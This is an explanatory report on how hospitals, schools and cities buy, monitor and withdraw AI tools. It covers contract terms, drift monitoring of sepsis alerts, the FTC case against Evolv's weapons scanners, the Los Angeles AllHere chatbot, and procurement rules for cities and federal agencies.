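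Paying a vendor for better patient outcomes is risky for both sides. A hospital with 200 sepsis patients a year, 15% of whom die, might promise a bonus if the rate falls to 13% or lower. Even if the tool did nothing, the hospital would have about a 25% chance of owing the bonus in any year because of random variation. The rate could also fall because staff began to record milder cases as sepsis. The vendor, meanwhile, could miss the bonus because nurses didn't answer the alerts or no intensive care bed was free, neither of which it can control.

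A hospital has to stop using an unsafe tool immediately, whatever the contract's notice period. Under the Council's sample language, a hospital can keep affected systems isolated after a serious incident until it is satisfied that the vendor has reduced the risk. The clause doesn't cover whether fees continue in the meantime. The contract should let the hospital suspend a tool as soon as it suspects harm and stop paying until the problem is fixed or ruled out. Otherwise, a committee may hesitate to switch off a tool the hospital is still paying for.

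The sample suggests letting either party end the contract permanently with 90 days' notice without cause, or 30 days for a breach that the other side doesn't fix. After the contract ends, the vendor must return the hospital's data within 30 days in a usable format and provide up to 40 hours of help moving to another system. The 90-day clause means a vendor could withdraw a tool that the hospital depends on. Elsewhere, the guide recommends at least 12 to 18 months' warning when a product reaches the end of its life, and a hospital would be wise to ask for the same warning whenever the vendor leaves.

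Mello's slides describe a buyer's market in which hospitals can ask for many of these terms, but the Council warns of one-sided contracts and vendors that refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement. Both can be true, because a large health system choosing among 20 AI scribes can walk away from a bad offer, while a small hospital has much less power over the company that supplies its health records system.

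### The AMA's proposal for dividing responsibility

Doctors usually have no say in these contracts, but patients can still sue them. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In it, the AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others build and introduce it, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

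In November the association adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires doctors to use a product that causes a harmful error, the hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors involved would be responsible.

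The AMA represents doctors, so it wants others to carry more of the risk. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that it favours "shared liability", whereas principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable. Cohen was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

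The AMA's case is strongest when a doctor can't check what the software did. Bettelheim reports the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The hospital and vendor can test the data feed, but a doctor with a patient in the room usually can't. The case is weaker when the doctor could easily have spotted the mistake, because broad protection from liability would reduce the doctor's incentive to check. Much would also depend on what "as intended" means. If a vendor's instructions require doctors to verify every recommendation, the vendor could argue that a doctor who accepted a wrong one had not used the product as intended.

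Such a law would make the contract more important for a hospital that makes a tool compulsory. The policy groups hospitals and vendors together, so they would still have to agree on how to split the cost. The insurance and disclosure requirements could help buyers more, especially small ones, because every vendor would have to meet them without buyers having to negotiate.

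## Monitoring a tool after deployment

A warranty or a right to withdraw protects a hospital only if someone notices that the tool has got worse. A tool's performance can change over time even when nobody has altered the tool, which researchers call drift. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after launch. Their behaviour changed although their design, inputs and thresholds stayed the same.

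### What can change

A hospital's patients may change after it deploys a tool, for example when it opens a cancer ward. Clinical practice changes too. If a new guideline tells doctors to order lactate tests earlier, a model that learned to treat those orders as a sign of sepsis may start flagging patients who are fairly healthy. Changes in diagnosis coding, such as recording milder cases as sepsis, can make a tool appear to improve or decline when only the labels have changed.

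Imaging tools also depend on the equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of the machines in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that image processing, dose and software versions varied between machines and over time. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it doesn't show whether this variation affects AI performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides more direct evidence from England, where researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms and then, without affecting care, on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The live data differed enough from the past data that the threshold needed recalibrating. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, some models for ultrasound images still worked after an update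 to the scanner's software, but others generalised poorly.

Finally, the vendor may change the model. An update can disrupt a ward's work even if it improves accuracy. If the new version's scores run higher, the old threshold will produce more alerts.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in four health systems before and after their first COVID-19 cases. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

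| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence could have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, or from the model reacting to a disease that did not exist when Epic trained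 it.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model got worse at detecting sepsis, but nurses had to answer the extra alerts either way. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

### A monitoring system, step by step

Stanford Health Care organises its monitoring around three questions, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*: whether the system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. The plan for each tool specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. For a sepsis model, a plan might look like this, with invented triggers:

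| Check | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daily | Lactate results are missing for 30% of patients, up from 5% | IT staff check the link to the laboratory |
| Outputs | Daily | The share of patients with an alert leaves its usual range | A data scientist looks for changes in the patients, the inputs or the model version |
| Staff response | Weekly | Nurses answer fewer than half of alerts within an hour | The clinical lead asks the nurses why |
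| Outcomes | Quarterly | PPV or sensitivity leaves its usual range, overall or for one group of patients | Clinicians review a sample of records |

Monitoring starts with the tool's inputs because they can reveal a fault within hours. A computer scientist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Comparing each day's results with the usual range might have caught the problem in days.

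Patient outcomes take the longest to monitor. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well it predicts survival at five days, which gives an earlier warning if its performance declines. The five-day measure is imperfect, because a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

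To distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, a hospital can set control limits. For a share, such as the share of patients with an alert, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal share and n is the number of patients in each measurement. The 24 hospitals had about 420 patients each before the pandemic, and 9% of them triggered an alert on a typical day. For a hospital of that size, the limits are 4.8% and 13.2%. Two weeks after the first case, the average hospital was down to 286 patients, which raises the upper limit to 14.1%, but the actual share was 15%. A hospital that followed the average pattern would therefore have been warned about a week before Michigan paused its nurses' alerts.

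The formula assumes that the normal share is stable, but hospital activity varies in regular patterns. One informaticist told Owens and colleagues that predictions drift even within the week, because people get more done on Monday than on Friday. Limits based on the hospital's own past variation will usually need to be wider than the formula's. Even with perfect limits, a measure checked daily will cross them by chance about once a year. Twenty tools with five daily measures each would therefore produce about 100 false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one.

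Outcome limits are much looser because they depend on the number of alerts. With a normal PPV of 25% and 100 alerts a month, the limits are 12% and 38%. If the true PPV fell to 15%, the monthly PPV would drop below the lower limit only about one month in four. With 400 alerts a month, the limits narrow to 18.5% and 31.5%, and the hospital would almost certainly notice the same drop.

If a hospital uses an AI judge to score an AI scribe's notes and the error rate rises, either the scribe or the judge may have changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases. If those scores change, the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show whether the judge is reliable on this month's patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases, including those the judge passed.

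### Who can switch it off

Detecting a fault helps little if nobody knows who may act on it. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This arrangement covers the necessary skills, but one of the three, or a deputy at night, still needs clear authority to suspend the tool without calling a meeting.

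Staff also need to know what to do when the tool is turned off. In their 2026 test of Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A hospital that depends on alerts in this way needs a substitute, such as having a nurse check every patient against simple clinical criteria, and should rehearse the switch before an emergency requires it.

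A tool whose performance declines slowly may never set off an alarm, so every tool should also have an expiry date. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes "sunset" clauses for systems that keep changing and that nobody can monitor properly. Such a system gets approval for a short period and has to pass validation again to stay in use. A hospital could apply the same rule to every tool, setting the expiry date a few months before the contract renews. The committee would then need evidence to keep a tool, instead of keeping it by default until someone finds evidence against it.

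### When acting on alerts distorts the figures

As in a pilot, alerts that prevent events make a model look worse, and in routine use this can trigger a false warning that the model is failing. Suppose 100 of 400 alerts are true, a PPV of 25%, and treatment prevents 40 of those events, leaving 60. The measured PPV falls to 15%, which is below the control limit of 18.5% and would trigger a warning on the control chart, even though the drop came from successful treatment. Measured sensitivity falls too. If the model missed another 50 events, its true sensitivity would be 67% (100 of 150), but the hospital would measure 55% (60 of 110).

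In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how much effective treatment can lower a model's measured performance, using a simulation they first published with Karandeep Singh in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They took a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and assumed that staff treated a growing share of flagged patients with increasing success. The measured AUROC fell as low as 0.24, far below chance, because the remaining events were mostly in patients with low scores. No hospital will reach that extreme, which requires nearly every alert to lead to a treatment that nearly always works. But a smaller drop could still lead a committee to abandon a good model. Retraining could be worse, since patients with those warning signs would usually do well in the new data and the new model might stop flagging them.

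In sepsis, the bias can run the other way, because alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define a case. Suppose 40 of the 300 patients with false alerts have failing organs for some other reason. If doctors order cultures and antibiotics for them as a precaution, all 40 become sepsis cases in the record, and the measured PPV rises from 25% to 35%.

Both biases can occur at once. If staff prevented 40 real cases and the alerts created 40 false ones, the measured PPV would stay at 25%. A stable PPV therefore doesn't prove that the tool's performance hasn't changed. The stable sepsis rates that Wong and colleagues found don't rule out bias either, because opposite effects of similar size could cancel out.

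### Ways to correct the figures

The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts for some patients at random and measure the model's performance on them. Measuring a PPV of 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 288 hidden alerts, and 72 of those patients would deteriorate. If staff could have prevented 40% of those events, about 29 patients would come to avoidable harm. Ansari and colleagues call this a perpetual or recurring randomised trial and point out that it becomes harder to justify once the alerts are part of standard care. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify for a tool that nobody has shown to help patients, since hiding its alerts may do no harm and the comparison would show whether the tool is worth having.

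Pausing the tool for everyone raises the same ethical problem and some practical ones. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that an established programme often has its own team, which the hospital would have to furlough or redeploy. They prefer a randomised trial. The standard analysis of such a trial measures accuracy only in the untreated group, but their method also uses the treated patients, weighted to represent what would have happened without treatment. In their tests, it picked the better of competing models more reliably than the standard analysis did. A hospital could therefore hide fewer alerts during the trial.

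*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that monitoring only untreated patients can produce more false alarms. These patients' outcomes are useful because treatment hasn't altered them. But doctors often leave patients untreated because they look well, and the mix of patients in this group changes as doctors come to trust the tool.

Introducing a tool ward by ward is easier to defend, because waiting wards lose nothing they already had. Randomising the order also helps separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same months. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites a trial of an early warning system called CONCERN that randomised groups of patients; preliminary results showed 35.6% fewer deaths. A staggered comparison is less useful for long-term monitoring because it ends when the last ward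 gets the tool, but a hospital could stagger the introduction of each major new version too.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures by calculation instead. In simplified form:

Corrected PPV = measured PPV + (events prevented / alerts)

To estimate how many events were prevented, the hospital multiplies the number of extra patients treated because of the tool by the average reduction in risk from treatment. If 200 extra patients were treated and treatment cut their risk by an average of 20 percentage points, the estimate is 40 prevented events. The corrected PPV is 15% + 40/400, or 25%. If the hospital wrongly put the reduction at 15 points, it would get 22.5%, so a moderate error in the estimated reduction has a limited effect here.

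The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can distort that estimate. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient and influence staff only through alerts. Epic's sepsis models rescore patients every 15 minutes, so the method doesn't yet apply to the tools that have caused the most trouble.

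For most hospitals, a randomised roll-out followed by regular review of patient records seems most practical. Reviewers can judge whether a flagged patient probably had sepsis before anyone acted, which a database query can't do. As in a local test, they should also review some unflagged patients.

### What monitoring costs and who does it

Reliable figures for the cost of monitoring are scarce. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes the work at UW Health in Wisconsin, which includes dashboards, a multidisciplinary committee, weekly reviews and checks on whether staff use the paid licences. It warns that hospitals may treat this work as general IT overhead and fail to notice when it takes staff away from other services.

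The Stanford audit team estimated that repeating one local test would take 75 hours. At that rate, a hospital with 20 tools would need roughly 1,500 hours to test each one once a year, which is most of a full-time job. Quarterly tests would take more than three people, not counting the time needed to check daily alarms. The cost of overseeing installed models was also one reason CHAI shifted from testing to monitoring. Speaking about AI in general, Nigam Shah of Stanford asked in Scientific American, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

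Sorting tools by risk keeps the work manageable. IHI reports that many organisations now monitor higher-risk models more intensively and review them more often. A lower-risk tool, such as a scheduling aid, might be checked only once a year.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that about 58% of American hospitals monitored their AI tools after implementation in 2024, and that most of those did not check continuously for drift. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that formed in 2019 to build and deploy its own algorithms but did not begin monitoring them in earnest until 2024.

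Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced, structured monitoring plan at any of their institutions. Nearly all the failures the experts described were found by chance or through ad hoc checks. Most of the experts knew that models degrade, so the lack of monitoring wasn't due to ignorance. Some described a fear of being left behind, and the researchers add that an institution may escape liability for harm it never knew about, which gives it a reason not to look. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, but most interviewees worked close to academic medicine, where monitoring should be strongest.

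### What vendors can see

A vendor can usually monitor whether its software is running, how often it fails, how many alerts it produces and how much customers use it. With hundreds of customers, it may also spot a fault that a single hospital would mistake for chance. But it generally can't see what happened to patients unless the hospital sends that information. It also has a commercial interest in good results.

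Averages across customers can also hide a local failure. If a model produces 12 alerts a day at each of 200 hospitals and a broken data feed stops the alerts at one, the vendor's total falls by only 0.5%. Discussing a model's move from a large academic system to a small community centre, a policy expert told Owens and colleagues, "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice."

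European law will require vendors to monitor high-risk systems after sale, once the postponed duties take effect. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the contract divide this work between vendor and buyer. A sensible division would have the vendor monitor software faults and version changes, and the hospital monitor staff responses and patient outcomes. The hospital needs a contractual right to the logs so that it has its own copy of the scores for this work.

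Buyers can also monitor a product without access to its internal workings. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulation at two NHS sites that tracked the images going into third-party radiology tools, the results coming out, and how often clinicians agreed with those results. The data stayed at each site, but a central team could compare patterns across them. Rising agreement isn't necessarily a good sign, because clinicians may have started to accept the tool's results without checking them. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, describes another approach for tools that detect brain bleeds. Separate models assess how uncertain the tool's prediction is for each scan, so radiologists can look more closely at the uncertain ones.

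### Reporting errors and pooling results

A single hospital may see a rare error once and dismiss it. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its confidential network for reporting medical device problems to include errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. The network accepts reports about AI tools used in patient care, such as scribes, as well as medical devices. By November, it had begun to receive reports involving AI.

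ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure. These are percentages of leaders, so they don't measure how often any tool fails.

Incident reports have the same limit. If ECRI received 30 reports about one scribe and 10 about another, the first might be worse, or it might just have ten times as many users or customers who are more careful about reporting. The reports can reveal a kind of failure nobody expected, but comparing failure rates requires a count of all the times each tool was used.

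A performance registry can supply that count. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which collects the results of imaging tools from participating sites, compares them with the radiologists' reports, and lets each site compare itself with others. If one hospital's agreement rate drops while the rest hold steady, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If they all drop after an update, the vendor needs to explain why. However, radiologists' reports can be wrong, and a radiologist who saw the AI's result first may have been swayed by it. A registry would need later biopsies or follow-up scans to find cases that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

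The FDA has no central system for tracking the more than 1,600 AI devices it has authorised, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The agency can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, but it has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much (Paragon Institute, 2025). In November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in hospitals. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget, and the contract covers devices, which excludes most AI scribes.

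## How schools, cities and government agencies buy AI

A hospital that buys a sepsis model can eventually count the patients who had sepsis, but a school that buys a weapons scanner usually can't find out how many weapons it missed. A district that buys a chatbot to improve learning may wait a year for test scores, which also depend on teachers, attendance and other factors. Public tender rules mainly guard against waste and corruption, and the usual school district checks don't test whether a product works. In most American districts, a vendor signs a data agreement, completes a security questionnaire and passes legal, privacy and security reviews, as Sequeira reports in *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (2026).

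### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry, and marks suspected weapons on a camera image for staff. Evolv advertised that people would not have to stop, take off their coats or empty their pockets, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency where Ferguson was then a commissioner, alleged that Evolv also claimed the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

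Utica, New York, bought AI scanners for 13 schools in 2022 for about $4 million. The district paid $370,000 and state grants covered the rest, according to the news site Central Current. On October 31, a student carried a knife past the scanners at Proctor High School and stabbed another student. The blade was seven inches long, according to the FTC, and the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the whole knife was more than nine inches long.

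Accounts differ on who misled the district. Brian Nolan, who had become acting superintendent days before the attack, told the radio station WIBX that his predecessor had assured the school board the system would stop all weapons, although Evolv had said at the start that it was not designed to detect knives. Nolan later accused the company of trying to "backtrack" on knives, according to The Intercept (2023). If the first account is right, a written answer from Evolv in the board's papers would have informed the board of the limit. The district spent another $250,000 to replace the scanners in its high schools.

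Other districts relied on demonstrations and visits. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina agreed to pay $4.9 million for four years of scanning at 21 high schools. Vice reviewed thousands of the district's emails and found no sign that the district had asked for more information on how the scanners worked. Before Charlotte signed, another district had warned it that the scanners had missed a Glock pistol at the setting that other district used every day. About a year later, the chief of staff of Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, visited Charlotte with an Evolv sales representative to see the scanners in use.

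Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) reconstructs how Jefferson County's school district came to buy scanners from Evolv. The district's chief of staff asked Evolv's sales representative for material for a proposal to the school board, including a section on the product's limitations. Evolv also sent links to tender documents from two other districts that had bought its scanners. Jefferson County's tender specified the scanning speed, the images on staff tablets and the position of the indicator lights. The requirements that Louisville Public Media published include no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

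A rival company estimated that its scanners would cost $3 million over five years, compared with $17 million for Evolv's. The rival's bid scored highest on price but lowest on conforming to the tender, and an Evolv reseller won a two-year contract worth $11.7 million. The district says that the process was fair and that the rival left out required information. Even so, writing a tender around one product can determine the winner before anyone scores the bids.

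These buyers had little independent evidence to consult. Evolv's marketing cited a field test by a university centre for stadium security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanner did relatively well. A 52-page version, which became public only because someone mistakenly released it in response to a records request, shows that the scanner found most guns but only 58% of knives.

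### What a scanner test would look like

A scanner, like a sepsis model, has an alarm threshold. After the stabbing, Utica raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. If half of 1,000 students set off the alarm each morning and each check takes a minute, staff spend a combined total of more than eight hours on checks, which leaves little of the promised saving in labour. Over a school year of 180 days, that adds up to about 90,000 false alarms. If ten students brought a knife during the year and the scanner detected every one, staff would make 9,000 unnecessary searches for each knife found.

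Measuring detection is easier for a school than for a hospital, because the school can create its own test cases. Police officers could carry each kind of knife and gun that worries the district through the weapons scanner 100 times, in bags with the usual laptops and binders. If the scanner detected a knife in 58 of 100 passes, its true detection rate under those conditions would plausibly be between 48% and 67%. The district would then count false alarms among ordinary students at the same sensitivity setting, because a vendor could otherwise quote detection at a high setting and false alarms at a low one.

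The usual measures of a scanner's performance are hard to interpret after installation. Granite School District in Utah pays $250,000 a year for staff to run its scanners, on top of a $280,000 lease. It reported a "strong correlation" between the scanners and a fall in weapons brought to school, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Students may have left their weapons at home, but a scanner that misses weapons would also reduce the number found. Random bag searches, done the same way before and after installation, would help distinguish between these explanations.

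### The FTC's order against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint and a proposed settlement on November 26, 2024, and a federal court approved the order on December 5. The order permanently bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing without competent and reliable evidence, according to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said publicly in reply that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not "the core efficacy" of its products, and that it had always encouraged customers to test independently.

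The order also let schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed more scanners over 45 days after starting. Excluding buyers that had run a pilot makes sense, because they had a chance to see the scanner's faults. The limit on the number of scanners is harder to justify. A district with one scanner in each of 21 high schools would not qualify, and Charlotte's emails suggest that a large buyer can be as poorly informed as a small one.

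Schools that cancelled owed no future fees but got no refund of what they had already paid. Without the FTC's order, Evolv could have demanded every remaining payment from a school that left early. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but objected that the contracts contained no right to cancel and that the FTC had no power to create one. Commissioner Ferguson voted for the provision but thought it was at the very edge of the agency's authority. Later buyers therefore shouldn't count on the FTC to add a right to cancel that their contract lacks.

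Evolv still gained customers after the case, adding 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In November, an Evolv scanner detected a gun at a Texas high school, KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports. That was a success, but it doesn't show how many guns the scanners miss. Some schools may soon have to buy some kind of detector. In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at every public school, according to Education Week (2026).

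### Los Angeles and the AllHere chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District hired AllHere, a Boston start-up, to build a chatbot called Ed for students and their families, for up to $6 million over five years. When the district unveiled it in March 2024, superintendent Alberto Carvalho said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). The buyer itself made this claim, before anyone could have measured the chatbot's effect on learning.

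About three months later, the district stopped working with AllHere, which it had paid $3 million (Fortune, 2026). The company had furloughed most of its staff, its founder Joanna Smith-Griffin had left, and a whistleblower had raised concerns about students' privacy. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the district still hoped to salvage the chatbot at that point.

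Little is public about how the district checked the company. Carvalho said that AllHere won the contract through legally required bidding and that he had no role in its selection. Reporters later found an invitation, dated five months before the board voted on the contract, to a meeting between district administrators and AllHere's leaders. According to LA School Report, an AllHere representative who was a longtime friend and business associate of Carvalho had called the meeting. The reporters could not confirm that it took place.

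The criminal case concerns what Smith-Griffin told investors, so AllHere has never had to defend the chatbot's performance in court. EdWeek Market Brief (2024) reports that prosecutors say Smith-Griffin claimed to have served several districts that never had a contract with the company. A buyer that received such a list could find the false entries with a few phone calls. Los Angeles could also have asked for audited accounts and paid in stages as working features arrived. Instead, it had paid half the maximum price of a five-year contract within months of the launch.

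The FBI carried out searches in February 2026, and the district put Carvalho, the L.A. schools superintendent, on paid leave. He resigned in June, denying wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him (KFYI's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026)). In August, Sequeira said Smith-Griffin had been charged with fraud and reported no conviction.

Sumner County, Tennessee, bought more cautiously. Its middle school reading scores had stopped rising, so it tried a reading tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. The other half could serve as a comparison group, though the comparison would be more reliable if the district chose the classrooms at random. Sequeira reports that Sumner kept the tool but gives no reading scores, so other districts can copy the trial but can't yet tell from it whether the tool improves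 reading.

### How AI reaches a city without review

Both school cases at least involved a contract that somebody had to approve. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that AI often arrives by other routes. In a full purchase, a city publishes its requirements, a committee scores the proposals, and lawyers negotiate a contract, which in some cities goes to the council for a vote. Other routes skip some or all of these steps:

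- An employee signs up for a free service, or pays for a cheap one with a city purchasing card.
- A company, foundation or university donates a tool. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software.
- The city "piggybacks" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms.
- A vendor adds AI features to software the city already uses.

The rules behind the first route use price as a measure of risk, which suits furniture better than AI. For example, one employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. In some cities, the IT department learned about such purchases only afterwards, if at all. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments by these informal routes. They did not count purchases, and their sample leaned towards large cities that already had contacts with researchers,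 so their interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of how widespread it is.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. Its value depended on the reviewer's authority. One IT director refused to buy a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", which city policy did not accept as an answer. In other cities, purchases went ahead despite reviewers' objections. Reviewers without training may not be able to make much use of even a good answer. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of fit but did not know what value would be good enough.

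### Federal rules, local forms and European clauses

The main US federal policy on buying AI is M-25-22, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. It covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor. Agencies must also stop vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. But the memorandum exempts AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so it doesn't cover the kind of purchase that city employees found hardest to control.

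A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and must pause or stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. M-25-22 appears to remain in force, since the OECD added it to its policy directory in May 2026 (OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026)). In December 2025 the budget office supplemented M-25-22 with M-26-04, which covers language models and requires contract terms on truthfulness and political neutrality. M-26-04 also directs agencies to obtain documents such as model cards. That same month, the health department proposed to stop requiring model cards for hospital software.

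Local governments can ask vendors to complete the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. They can also use the coalition's Vendor Agreement, a contract addendum that requires the vendor to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit performance. Both are voluntary, and most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. Vendors that declined to complete a FactSheet often cited intellectual property. Neither document helps when a city gets a tool for free or through a piggyback contract, because the city usually accepts the existing terms.

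Public buyers in the European Union can attach model clauses to their AI contracts. A group of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated the clauses in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the AI Act and requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system and its data, keep logs, allow human oversight, reach agreed levels of accuracy and submit to audits. A lighter version covers other systems. The EU has postponed the Act's own duties for high-risk systems, but a city can already impose these requirements by contract. The clauses leave payment, liability and acceptance of the product to the rest of the contract, so the buyer still has to write the test that the tool must pass and say what happens if it fails.

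There is almost no evidence that any of these instruments leads governments to buy better tools. The closest is the study of completed FactSheets, which shows what vendors write on the form but not whether governments then reject weak products. Researchers could compare contracts signed before and after a government adopts an instrument, and count how many state a performance figure, how many buyers tested that figure, and how many tools met it.

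### Differences from hospitals

Hospitals start with better test data because they hold years of records with known outcomes, and they can often run a model on those records silently. Cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues usually had to sign a contract before they could use a product at all, and vendors reported results on their own private datasets. After deployment, one city wanted to check its gunshot detection system, but the vendor neither shared evaluations nor explained how to do one, so staff devised their own measures. Public buyers could still do more testing. For example, a city could check how a chatbot answers last year's enquiries from residents, and a school could check whether a scanner detects a knife.

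A buyer's expertise depends on its size as much as its sector. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, and neither could most small hospitals. But a hospital committee usually includes clinicians who can recognize a missed diagnosis, while a school board may have nobody with experience of security screening. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

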